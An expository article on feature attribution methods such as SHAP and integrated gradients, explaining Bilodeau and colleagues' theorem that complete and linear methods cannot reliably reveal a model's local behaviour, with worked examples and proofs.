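# Impossibility theorems on what feature attributions can reveal

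## What is a feature attribution, and what do people conclude from it?

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine learning models. A predictive model takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. For a given model and borrower, an attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative score for its share in the prediction. A bank can use the scores to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. A hospital's engineers can use the scores to check whether a diagnostic model responds to the lung or to a watermark in the corner of the X-ray.

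An impossibility theorem about feature attribution shows that no method with certain desirable properties can also provide certain information about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one that covers SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, and concerns the conclusions people most often draw from attribution scores.

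The model $f$ takes as input an example $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$, the case under examination, with one entry per feature. In a lending model, $x_1$ might be income and $x_2$ a credit score. In an image classifier, each pixel is a feature and $f$ is the score for one class, such as "fireboat". An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$, one per feature. The list is specific to one model and one example, so each loan applicant gets their own.

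Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare the example with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. A neural network usually cannot run with an input missing, so a neutral value has to replace it, such as a black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word. The baseline can also be a distribution of inputs, often the training data, in which case the method averages over many comparisons.

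The choice of baseline changes the scores a good deal. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, trained a network on American health survey data to predict death within fifteen years and attributed its prediction for an older man. Against a baseline of the general population, age and sex received large scores. Against a baseline of other older men, the score for sex disappeared, the score for age shrank, and physical activity received a much larger score. The model and the man were the same both times, but the scores compared him with different groups.

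### Computing the scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output in each feature at the example:

$$\phi_j^{\text{grad}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

If the slope is 3, raising $x_j$ by a tiny amount $h$ raises the output by about $3h$. The slope doesn't depend on a baseline. Two related methods also use the model's behavior near the example. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points nearby. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of $f$ at such points and uses its coefficients as scores.

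Integrated gradients collects slopes along a route instead of at one point. Start at a baseline input $x'$, walk in a straight line to the example, average the slope in feature $j$ along the way, and multiply by the distance that feature $j$ has covered:

$$\phi_j^{\text{IG}} = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the walk completed. Software approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. If the baseline is a distribution, one averages the result over starting points drawn from it.

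SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Draw an input from the baseline and put the features in a random order. Then switch them one at a time from their baseline values to the example's values, and note how far the output moves when feature $j$ has its turn. The SHAP score is the average of that movement over all orders and all baseline draws:

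$$\phi_j^{\text{SHAP}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big[f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline distribution, $X$ is one draw from it, $S$ is the set of features already switched, and "rest" means the features that still have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

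This is the marginal, or interventional, version of SHAP, in which the absent features take their values from the baseline draw regardless of the present features' values. Conditional SHAP instead averages over the values the absent features tend to take given the present ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then assumed independent features to make it computable, which turns it into the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as the standard, while Bilodeau and colleagues observe that most software computes the marginal version, which is the one their theorem addresses.

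Conditional and marginal SHAP can differ even on whether a model uses a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, construct a model that squares one feature and does not use a second, correlated one. In their example, the model's output is 25 and its average output is about 2.5. Conditional SHAP splits the difference evenly between the two features, so the unused feature gets about 11.25, while marginal SHAP gives it zero.

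### A product of two features

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the example $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, with baseline $(0, 0)$, where it is 0.

The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient at the example is $(3, 2)$.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, which consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The slope in $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages $3/2$ along the line. Multiplying this average by the change in $x_1$, which is 2, gives $x_1$ a score of 3. The slope in $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is also 3.

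SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can switch. If $x_1$ switches first, the output stays at 0, because $0 \times 0$ and $2 \times 0$ are equal, so $x_1$ gets 0. Switching $x_2$ then raises the output to $2 \times 3 = 6$, so $x_2$ gets 6. In the other order, $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0. Each feature's average is therefore 3.

SHAP and integrated gradients both return $(3, 3)$, which adds up to 6, the whole difference in output between the example and the baseline. The gradient is $(3, 2)$, which adds up to 5, a number with no particular meaning. But the gradient is the better guide to small changes. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 takes the output to 6.3, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 takes it only to 6.2, and the equal scores don't show this difference.

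If the baseline is $(2, 0)$ instead, the example and the baseline agree on $x_1$, so both methods give $x_1$ zero and $x_2$ the full 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same comparison at $(1, 1)$ in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that both sets of scores are valid, each relative to its own baseline. A baseline that is $(0, 0)$ half the time and $(2, 0)$ the other half gives the average of the two answers, $(1.5, 4.5)$, which again adds up to 6.

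### Completeness and linearity

The property that SHAP and integrated gradients share in this example is completeness. A method is complete if, for every model, baseline and example,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

The scores sum to the model's output at the example minus its average output on the baseline. Other authors call this property efficiency or local accuracy. SHAP satisfies it for any model, because each ordering of the features moves from the baseline to the example in steps, and the changes in output at each step add up to the total change. For integrated gradients, it follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line from the baseline to the example. This requires the model to be reasonably smooth, and a continuous derivative is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the result under a weaker condition, differentiability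 almost everywhere, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that this is not sufficient in general.

The second property is linearity, and here the theorem uses a less demanding definition than the usual one. Suppose that the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

so that no feature changes the effect of another. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if the score of feature $j$ in such a model is simply the score the method would give to $f_j$ taken alone, with feature $j$'s own part of the baseline. The definition places no restriction on models in which features interact.

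The more common axiom in the literature covers all models. It requires the attribution of a sum of models to be the sum of their attributions, with any weights carried through. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates it with ensembles of voting models, where the ensemble's scores should be the weighted sum of its members' scores. The theorem's version follows from this axiom and a second one, that a feature the model does not use gets a score of zero. By the first axiom, feature $j$'s score in $f$ is the sum of its scores in $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_p$. Of these models, only $f_j$ uses feature $j$, so by the second axiom all the other terms are zero.

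With completeness added, the score of a feature in a sum of one-feature functions is fixed exactly:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f_j(X_j).$$

All complete and linear methods therefore agree on these models and can differ only where features interact. For example, for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, thought the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

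The plain gradient is also linear, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. But it does not satisfy completeness, and much of the argument against it in the 2010s was based on that.

### Why completeness won trust

The standard complaint about gradients is that they can be zero for a feature that matters, because the model has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, like a lender's score that improves with income up to a threshold. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire change in output from the baseline $x = 0$. Integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1, which is the average slope between the baseline and the input (one half) times the distance (2). A complete method cannot give zero here,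 because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change.

The gradient of zero correctly describes the effect of small changes at $x = 2$. It fails only as an explanation of how the output came to differ from the baseline. People who work on deep networks wanted that explanation, and they had seen gradients highlight irrelevant parts of images.

Completeness also gave attributions the same unit as the model's output. If a feature scores 3 out of a total of 6, it seems to have contributed half of that total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with grounding "the magnitude and sign of attributions". One use Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind is explaining a model that sets insurance premiums, where people would naturally want an itemised account that adds up to the price.

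Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness theorem for methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. Only Shapley values combine completeness, a score of zero for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. LIME with its usual settings violates completeness or consistency. Sundararajan and colleagues proved a similar theorem that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. To a practitioner choosing between a dozen methods, results like these can seem like a reason to settle on Shapley values or integrated gradients.

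Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that the Shapley theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, and that different definitions yield very different scores, each unique only under its own definition.

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they turned to axioms because no test they could think of could separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or from the side effects of altering the input. For example, a researcher can alter the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the output drops, but the altered picture may be unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case a drop proves little.

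### Reading the scores

People usually use feature attributions to learn what the model would do if something were different. They often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score at or near zero to mean that the feature does not matter.

An adviser relies on the first reading when telling a rejected applicant which way to change a feature to improve the decision, a task known as recourse. An engineer relies on the second when concluding that a model does not use a spurious feature, one that should not affect the output, such as the watermark. Both readings are claims about local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when a feature moves within a stated distance of its current value.

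These readings come from linear models. If $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_p x_p + b$, SHAP and integrated gradients both give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the feature's average on the baseline. For a feature above its baseline average, a positive score means a positive coefficient, and a zero score means a zero coefficient. Someone who learned to read coefficients in regression will carry the habit over to a neural network without noticing that the same inferences need a new justification there. Under the axioms, a feature that the model does not use gets a score of zero. Readers infer the converse, that a feature with a zero score is unused, but no axiom implies this and it can be false.

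*Artificial intelligence annotated clinical-pathologic risk model to predict outcomes*, a study of advanced gastric cancer, computed Shapley values for a model of mortality risk, with signs set so that a positive value meant lower predicted risk. It concluded from the positive values for surgery and chemotherapy that these treatments could improve survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues single out a case that concerns the second reading, *Evaluating Eligibility Criteria of Oncology Trials Using Real-World Data and AI*, which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), eight in ten people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer did not qualify for a drug trial, and researchers sometimes copied the entry rules from earlier studies. Liu's team wanted to know which rules trials could drop. Their tool, Trial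 Pathfinder, used the health records of 61,094 patients to re-create trials under different sets of rules.

The features here are the eligibility criteria, each either applied or not. The output is the hazard ratio for survival, roughly the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a lower ratio favors the drug. A criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when that criterion is added, taken over all combinations of the other criteria. Liu's team wrote that values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". A criterion with no effect would score zero, but so would one that raised the ratio in some combinations and lowered it by as much in others.

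*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria on this basis doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. The change in hazard ratio comes from recomputing the treatment effect for the wider group of patients, so the result for the relaxed rules as a whole does not depend on how Shapley values are interpreted, although the claim about what each criterion does by itself is more sensitive to that interpretation.

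Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, applied a modified version of the method outside cancer, to trials of dupilumab, an antibody treatment, in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Their output was the ratio of the flare-up rate among treated patients to the rate in the comparison group. They took values near zero to suggest that a criterion has no significant effect, and negative values to mean that applying it lowers the ratio, which makes the drug look better. They kept only the criteria with negative values, 10 of 21 for asthma and 9 of 29 for COPD, which raised the number of eligible patients in the COPD records from 4,333 to 118,739.

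## What does the main theorem say, and what does it assume?

Suppose an engineer sees a near-zero score on a watermark and concludes that the model does not respond to it. Bilodeau and colleagues treat deciding whether the model responds as a hypothesis test, and measure how reliable the engineer's conclusion can be. Their result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, and to every rule for interpreting the scores.

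### From scores to tests

A user wants to know how the model's output changes as feature $j$ of an example $x$ moves between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$, for some distance $\delta$. The user writes down two candidate answers, a null hypothesis and an alternative. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over this range, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. For a loan applicant wondering whether to pay off some debt, the null hypothesis could be that the predicted risk of default rises with debt over the range, and the alternative that it falls.

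The model class $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model that the user considers possible before seeing the attribution. Its subset $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that behave near $x$ as the null hypothesis describes, and its subset $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those that behave there as the alternative describes. Some models can belong to neither subset, such as one that responds very slightly to the watermark. Membership in either subset depends only on what a model in $\mathcal{F}$ does within $\delta$ of $x$, so two models in $\mathcal{F}_0$ can differ completely everywhere else.

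A test is a rule for choosing between the hypotheses when the attribution is the only information about which model is in use. Formally, it is a function $h$ that takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule "reject if the absolute value of the watermark's score exceeds 0.1" returns only 0 or 1, but the definition also allows randomized rules. The person applying the test may know the example and the baseline and may use all $p$ scores, but cannot run the model on other inputs.

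Two numbers describe how good a test is:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Here $\phi(f)$ is the list of scores for model $f$ at the example, and "inf" stands for the lowest value over the set. Specificity is therefore the lowest chance, over all models in $\mathcal{F}_0$, of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all models in $\mathcal{F}_1$, of correctly rejecting it. In medicine the same terms describe averages over people, but here they are guarantees that hold for every model in the set. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ had only three models, and a test kept the null hypothesis with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for them, its specificity would be 0.2, although the average is above 0.6.

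A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1, which add up to 2. A test that ignores the attribution is random guessing, and its specificity and sensitivity add up to 1 however often it rejects the null hypothesis. For example, a test that rejects 30% of the time regardless of the scores is right 70% of the time for every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and 30% of the time for every model in $\mathcal{F}_1$, so its specificity is 0.7 and its sensitivity is 0.3. An attribution has some guaranteed value for the question only if a test that uses it can get the sum above 1.

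### The bound

The main result, Theorem 3.3 in the paper, is that no such test exists. For any complete and linear attribution method, and under two assumptions about the baseline and the model class, every test satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A test with a specificity of 0.95 therefore has a sensitivity of at most 0.05, which a user could also get by ignoring the scores and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The proof constructs a model from $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model from $\mathcal{F}_1$ with identical attributions. If a test rejects with probability $q$ given those attributions, it is correct with probability $1 - q$ for the first model and $q$ for the second, so its guaranteed specificity is at most $1 - q$ and its guaranteed sensitivity is at most $q$.

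For a deterministic rule, specificity and sensitivity are each either 0 or 1, so at least one of them must be 0. For the engineer's rule of rejecting above 0.1, both are 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the example with any score, so there is a model that is constant near $x$ and has a large score, and another that varies a great deal and scores zero. The rule is wrong about both models. A coin flip does better by this measure, which shows how strict the measure is and is not a reason to use a coin.

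The bound holds for any function $h$ of the scores, including a classifier trained on thousands of attributions. More computing time doesn't help, because the theorem concerns exact scores, not estimates. The bound is the same even when the two behaviours are very different, for example when the output rises by 1 over the range under one hypothesis and falls by 1,000 under the other.

### What the baseline must include

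The assumption about the baseline is that it puts some weight outside the range under study:

$$\Pr_{X \sim \mu}\big(|X_j - x_j| > \delta\big) > 0.$$

Suppose a lending model has a single feature, income in thousands of dollars, and an applicant earns 50. We want to know whether the output rises or falls by 1 for each extra thousand between 45 and 55, so $\delta$ is 5. If the baseline is an income of 47, completeness requires the score to be $f(50) - f(47)$, which is 3 if the output rises and −3 if it falls. The sign of the score therefore answers the question, and specificity and sensitivity are both 1. If the baseline is 30, the score is $f(50) - f(30)$, which also depends on how the output changes between 30 and 45, and neither hypothesis restricts that change.

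Most baselines in use meet the condition. If the baseline is the training data, some people in it will almost certainly have incomes more than 5 away from the applicant's. Even 1% is enough, because the theorem's model class doesn't limit how much the output can change at those incomes. The condition fails if $\delta$ is so large that every baseline value falls within the range. It can also fail if the baseline is a single input whose value for the feature is close to the example's, such as an all-black image when the feature is a dark pixel in a photograph.

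The theorem does not cover the dark pixel, but attributions are no more informative there. If the pixel is exactly black, it matches its baseline value, so SHAP and integrated gradients both give it a score of zero, however strongly the model would react to brightening it. The example with an income of 47 works because the baseline is close to, but different from, the applicant's income, and because each hypothesis fixes the slope over the whole range.

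### What the user must not already know

The theorem assumes that the model class $\mathcal{F}$ is rich enough. For each of the two local behaviours, $\mathcal{F}$ must contain every continuous function that behaves that way within the range and is piecewise linear outside it, meaning that its graph there consists of straight segments. Two pieces outside the range are enough, which for a single feature means one straight line on each side. This requirement is much weaker than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. That paper, which proposes neural networks that attribute their own outputs to groups of features, describes the theorem as one about complex functions with many linear pieces.

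Small neural networks can do this. The most common building block of such networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In the lending example, two of these units produce a model that is constant between 45 and 55:

$$f(x) = a\max(0,\, x - 55) + b\max(0,\, 45 - x).$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ set the slopes on the two sides and can take any value without affecting the flat stretch in the middle. A sloping stretch requires two more units, because $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. ReLU networks can produce only piecewise linear functions, so their local behaviours must also be piecewise linear, which still allows constant, steadily rising and steadily falling behaviour.

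Linear models do not meet the assumption, because a linear model that is flat between 45 and 55 is flat everywhere and cannot rise afterwards. As a result, their scores are informative. Suppose a feature is 20 above its baseline average, the null hypothesis is that its coefficient is zero, and the alternative is that its coefficient is at least 1 in size. The score is 20 times the coefficient, so it is 0 under the null hypothesis and at least 20 in size under the alternative. A test that rejects the null hypothesis when the score is above 10 in size is therefore always right.

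Whether the theorem applies depends on which models the user can rule out, not on the shape of the model in use. It still applies to a network that training has made almost linear if the user has no way of knowing that. A user with good reason to exclude sharp turns has a smaller class of possible models than the theorem assumes. Bilodeau and colleagues note that they can relax the assumption to Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so the result does not depend on unlimited steepness.

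A tight limit on how fast the output can change, together with a nearby baseline, can still make the inference valid. Suppose the lender knows that the output never changes by more than 1 per thousand dollars, and the baseline is an income of 42. A model that rises by 1 per thousand between 45 and 55 gains 5 between 45 and 50 and can gain or lose at most 3 between 42 and 45, so its score is between 2 and 8. A model that falls at the same rate scores between −8 and −2, so the sign of the score again shows whether the model rises or falls. With a baseline of 30, the output can gain or lose up to 15 between 30 and 45, and the two sets of possible scores overlap.

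Decision trees, which analysts often explain with SHAP, are a less obvious exclusion. A tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and returns one fixed number for each group, so its output is constant within a group and jumps at the boundaries. The theorem assumes that the model class contains certain continuous functions, which a class of only trees lacks. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related negative result for SHAP on trees of unlimited depth, using a different definition of an informative explanation.

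### Which methods fall outside

The proof uses both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which lacks completeness. But the gradient does not show whether the slope changes over a distance of $\delta$.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, make a similar argument for a method that ranks a language model's internal components by how much they matter for an output. The method learns an order, and adding the same constant to every score leaves that order unchanged, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular total. They conclude that the theorem does not constrain their method. The argument would not work for a ranking computed from SHAP scores, because that ranking is a function of the scores, and the theorem covers every test that uses such a function.

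Conditional SHAP, which fills in absent features with values that tend to go with the present ones, is complete but not linear. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by extending their example of a model that squares one feature and does not use a second, correlated one. They add the second feature to the output, making the model a sum of two one-feature functions. The squared feature raises the output by 22.5 over its average and the second feature raises it by 4, so a complete and linear method must return 22.5 and 4. Conditional SHAP returns 13.25 for each. In their data, either feature's value is enough to identify the example, so whichever feature is added first gets credit for the entire change.

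Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar impossibility result to hold for conditional SHAP, but they do not prove one. Their bound already applies to conditional SHAP when the features are independent, because conditional SHAP and SHAP are then the same. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the condition for the conditional and marginal versions to agree as uncorrelated features, but strictly they must be independent, which is a stronger condition.

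### Guarantees and error rates

The theorem doesn't give an error rate, so summarising it as "SHAP is no better than a coin toss" wrongly suggests that SHAP is wrong half the time. Suppose a class contains 100 models, half of them constant near the example and half varying, and a test correctly classifies 49 models in each half. The test is right 98% of the time, but its specificity and sensitivity are both zero, because each is defined by the worst case in its half and the test gets one model wrong in each. The theorem means that a user can't count on the test without knowing more about which model they have.

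Random guessing also doesn't have to mean even odds. If a model is flat in nine features out of ten, someone who always answers "flat" is right 90% of the time without looking at any scores. An accuracy of 90% from SHAP would then be no better than this guessing, and 50% would be much worse.

Later papers vary in how carefully they put this. Arora and colleagues correctly write that a complete and linear method "can fail to beat random guessing". Günther and colleagues write that attributions "often fail" to test properties of the model in general settings, but the theorem does not show how often they fail. They are more careful about their own negative results, which they do not take to mean that explanations are wrong or useless. In their view, an explanation can be a good heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, but problems arise in high-risk settings where people need to rely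 on it.

In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, completeness and linearity together conflict with giving a guarantee about local behaviour. The two properties are compatible with each other, and SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Many other impossibility theorems show that the desirable properties themselves cannot occur together. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) has a simple example. Suppose the scores must add up to the output itself, with no baseline subtracted, and a feature that the model doesn't use must score zero. A model that returns 5 for every input uses none of its features, so its scores are all zero and cannot add up to 5.

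### The worst-case objection

Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all the models in a rich class, so a single strange function can bring either down to zero. A hospital's network, fitted to real X-rays, may be nothing like that function. One could reasonably object that a theorem about the worst case proves little about the models people use.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary significance tests have to meet the same standard. A test at the 5% level must keep its false positive rate at or below 5% in every situation that the null hypothesis allows. A t-test of whether a drug changes blood pressure, for example, must do this whether patients' readings vary a little or a lot. A test whose false positive rate averaged 5% but reached 60% for some kinds of patients would not be acceptable to anyone who couldn't tell which kind they had.

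This comparison works for specificity, which the worked example covers, but less well for sensitivity. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect and the alternative is that it has any effect at all. Some effects are so small that the test detects them barely more than 5% of the time, so its worst-case sensitivity is 0.05. With a specificity of 0.95, the sum is 1, so by the theorem's measure a respectable significance test is no better than guessing.

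Statisticians avoid this by leaving tiny effects out of the alternative. If the alternative is an effect of at least half a standard deviation, and the researcher knows the standard deviation, a two-sided test on 50 patients detects it at least 94% of the time. The sum is then about 1.89, and recruiting more patients raises it.

Neither remedy works for attributions, so the theorem is not just a result of using a harsh measure. The bound still holds after the user removes every model close to the null hypothesis from the alternative. The user also can't do anything equivalent to recruiting more patients, because the scores are already exact.

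The harder part of the objection is that training may rarely or never produce some of the functions in the theorem's model class. Someone who has to certify that a diagnostic model does not use a watermark cannot dismiss those functions without evidence, but someone looking for a hint about where to investigate next can accept that risk. Bilodeau and colleagues ran separate experiments to find out how often such functions occur among trained networks.

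## Why can two models that behave oppositely get the same attribution?

The bound in Theorem 3.3 depends on two models that behave oppositely near the example but receive identical scores. Theorem 3.4 in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper shows that, under the theorem's two assumptions, any behaviour of a feature near the example can occur with any attribution score, so such pairs always exist. A one-feature model made of a few straight lines shows why.

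### A rising model and a falling model

Suppose two models each take a single feature $t$, the example is $t = 0$, and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1. The user wants to know how the output changes as $t$ goes from −0.2 to 0.2. In that range, the rising model returns $t$ and the falling model returns $-t$.

To the left of −0.2, each model stays flat at the value it has there. To the right of 0.2, each continues from its value there in a straight line with slope $b$, which is the same for both:

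$$f_{\text{rise}}(t) = \begin{cases} -0.2 & t < -0.2 \\ t & -0.2 \le t \le 0.2 \\ 0.2 + b(t - 0.2) & t > 0.2 \end{cases} \qquad f_{\text{fall}}(t) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & t < -0.2 \\ -t & -0.2 \le t \le 0.2 \\ -0.2 + b(t - 0.2) & t > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the example minus the average output on the baseline. The output at the example is 0 for both models, so each model's score depends only on that average.

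If $b = 0$, the rising model returns −0.2 on the left 40% of the baseline and 0.2 on the right 40%, which cancel, and it averages zero on the middle 20%, so its overall average is zero. The falling model has the signs reversed, so it also averages zero. For any $b$, a draw from the baseline lands to the right of 0.2 with probability 0.4, and those draws are on average 0.4 past 0.2. The slope therefore adds $0.4 \times 0.4 \times b = 0.16b$ to the average of either model, and both models score $-0.16b$.

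With $b = 0$, both models score 0. With $b = -6.25$, both score 1.

| | Rising, $b = 0$ | Falling, $b = 0$ | Rising, $b = -6.25$ | Falling, $b = -6.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output at −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Output at 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Output at 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −4.8 | −5.2 |
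| Baseline average | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reader who takes a score of 1 to mean that raising the feature raises the output will be right about the rising model but wrong about the falling one. If the score is 0 and the reader concludes that the feature doesn't matter, they will be wrong about both models.

The same $b$ works for both models here because the example is in the middle of the baseline. With other baselines, the two models may need different slopes. For instance, if the baseline is the single input 1, a score of 1 requires an output of −1 at that input. The rising model reaches −1 from an output of 0.2 with a slope of −1.5, and the falling model reaches it from an output of −0.2 with a slope of −1.

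### The general proof

Let $g$ be any continuous function that describes how the output should change with feature $j$ between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$, and let $s$ be any number. We want a model that follows $g$ in this range and whose attribution score for feature $j$ is $s$.

In a sum of one-feature functions, linearity reduces the problem to feature $j$'s own function $f_j$, and completeness fixes the score as $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ on the baseline. We can't change $f_j(x_j)$, which equals $g(x_j)$, but we can set the average by choosing $f_j$ outside the range.

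The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range. Suppose that some of it is to the right, above $r = x_j + \delta$. (If it is all to the left, the same argument works in mirror image.) Let $f_j$ follow $g$ within the range, stay flat to the left of it, and continue with slope $b$ to the right. Each piece starts from the value of $g$ at the edge, so the function has no jumps. Its baseline average is

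$$A + bM, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\max(0,\, X_j - r),$$

where $A$ is the average for $b = 0$. The number $M$ is positive because the baseline sometimes exceeds $r$. The score is $g(x_j) - A - bM$, and it equals $s$ if

$$b = \frac{g(x_j) - A - s}{M}.$$

In the numerical example, $A$ is 0 and $M$ is 0.16.

The proof divides by $M$, so it has to assume that the baseline has some weight outside the range. Without any, $M$ would be zero on both sides, and no choice of slope would affect the score. With very little, the proof still works but needs steeper slopes. If only 1% of the baseline is above $r$, at an average distance of 0.4 from it, $M$ is 0.004, and the slope must change by 250 to change the score by 1.

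If the model doesn't use the other features, they all score zero. We can also design the model to give them any scores we like. If feature $k$ contributes $c\,|x_k' - x_k|$ to the output when its value is $x_k'$, its score is $-c$ times the average distance between the baseline and the example in that feature. We can therefore get any score by choosing $c$, unless the baseline always has the same value as the example in that feature.

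All complete and linear methods agree on sums of one-feature functions, so users who trust a result because several of these methods agree can't tell from that agreement whether the output rises or falls.

### From the construction to the bound

Theorem 3.3 follows from Theorem 3.4, which shows that for any list of scores $\phi$, there is a model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ that both have these scores. A test $h$ is right about the first with probability $1 - h(\phi)$ and about the second with probability $h(\phi)$, so its specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1.

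The construction in fact implies something stronger. Take a test that uses only the score of feature $j$. Both sets contain models with every possible score, so the worst case for specificity is the score at which the test is most likely to reject, and the worst case for sensitivity is the score at which it is least likely to. The sum is therefore

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \big(\sup h - \inf h\big),$$

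where "sup" and "inf" are the highest and lowest rejection probabilities over all scores. Suppose a test rejects with probability 0.9 when the score is above 0.1, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Its specificity is 0.1 and its sensitivity is 0.2, which add up to 0.3. A test reaches 1 only if it rejects with the same probability whatever the score is, which is random guessing.

### The influence of distant inputs

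The two models get the same score because a complete method compares the input with the whole baseline, most of which can be far away. In the numerical example, only a fifth of the baseline is between −0.2 and 0.2. The model's outputs at distant inputs can cancel whatever the local behaviour contributes to the score.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) describe it as a common misunderstanding that SHAP reflects how the model behaves near the example. They point out that Shapley values depend on the example's coordinates but not on its local neighbourhood, and so are unrelated to the gradient. The neighbourhood does matter a little if some baseline draws fall inside it. But if the baseline is the single input 1, the SHAP score at 0 in a one-feature model is $f(0) - f(1)$, which doesn't depend on the model's values between 0 and 1.

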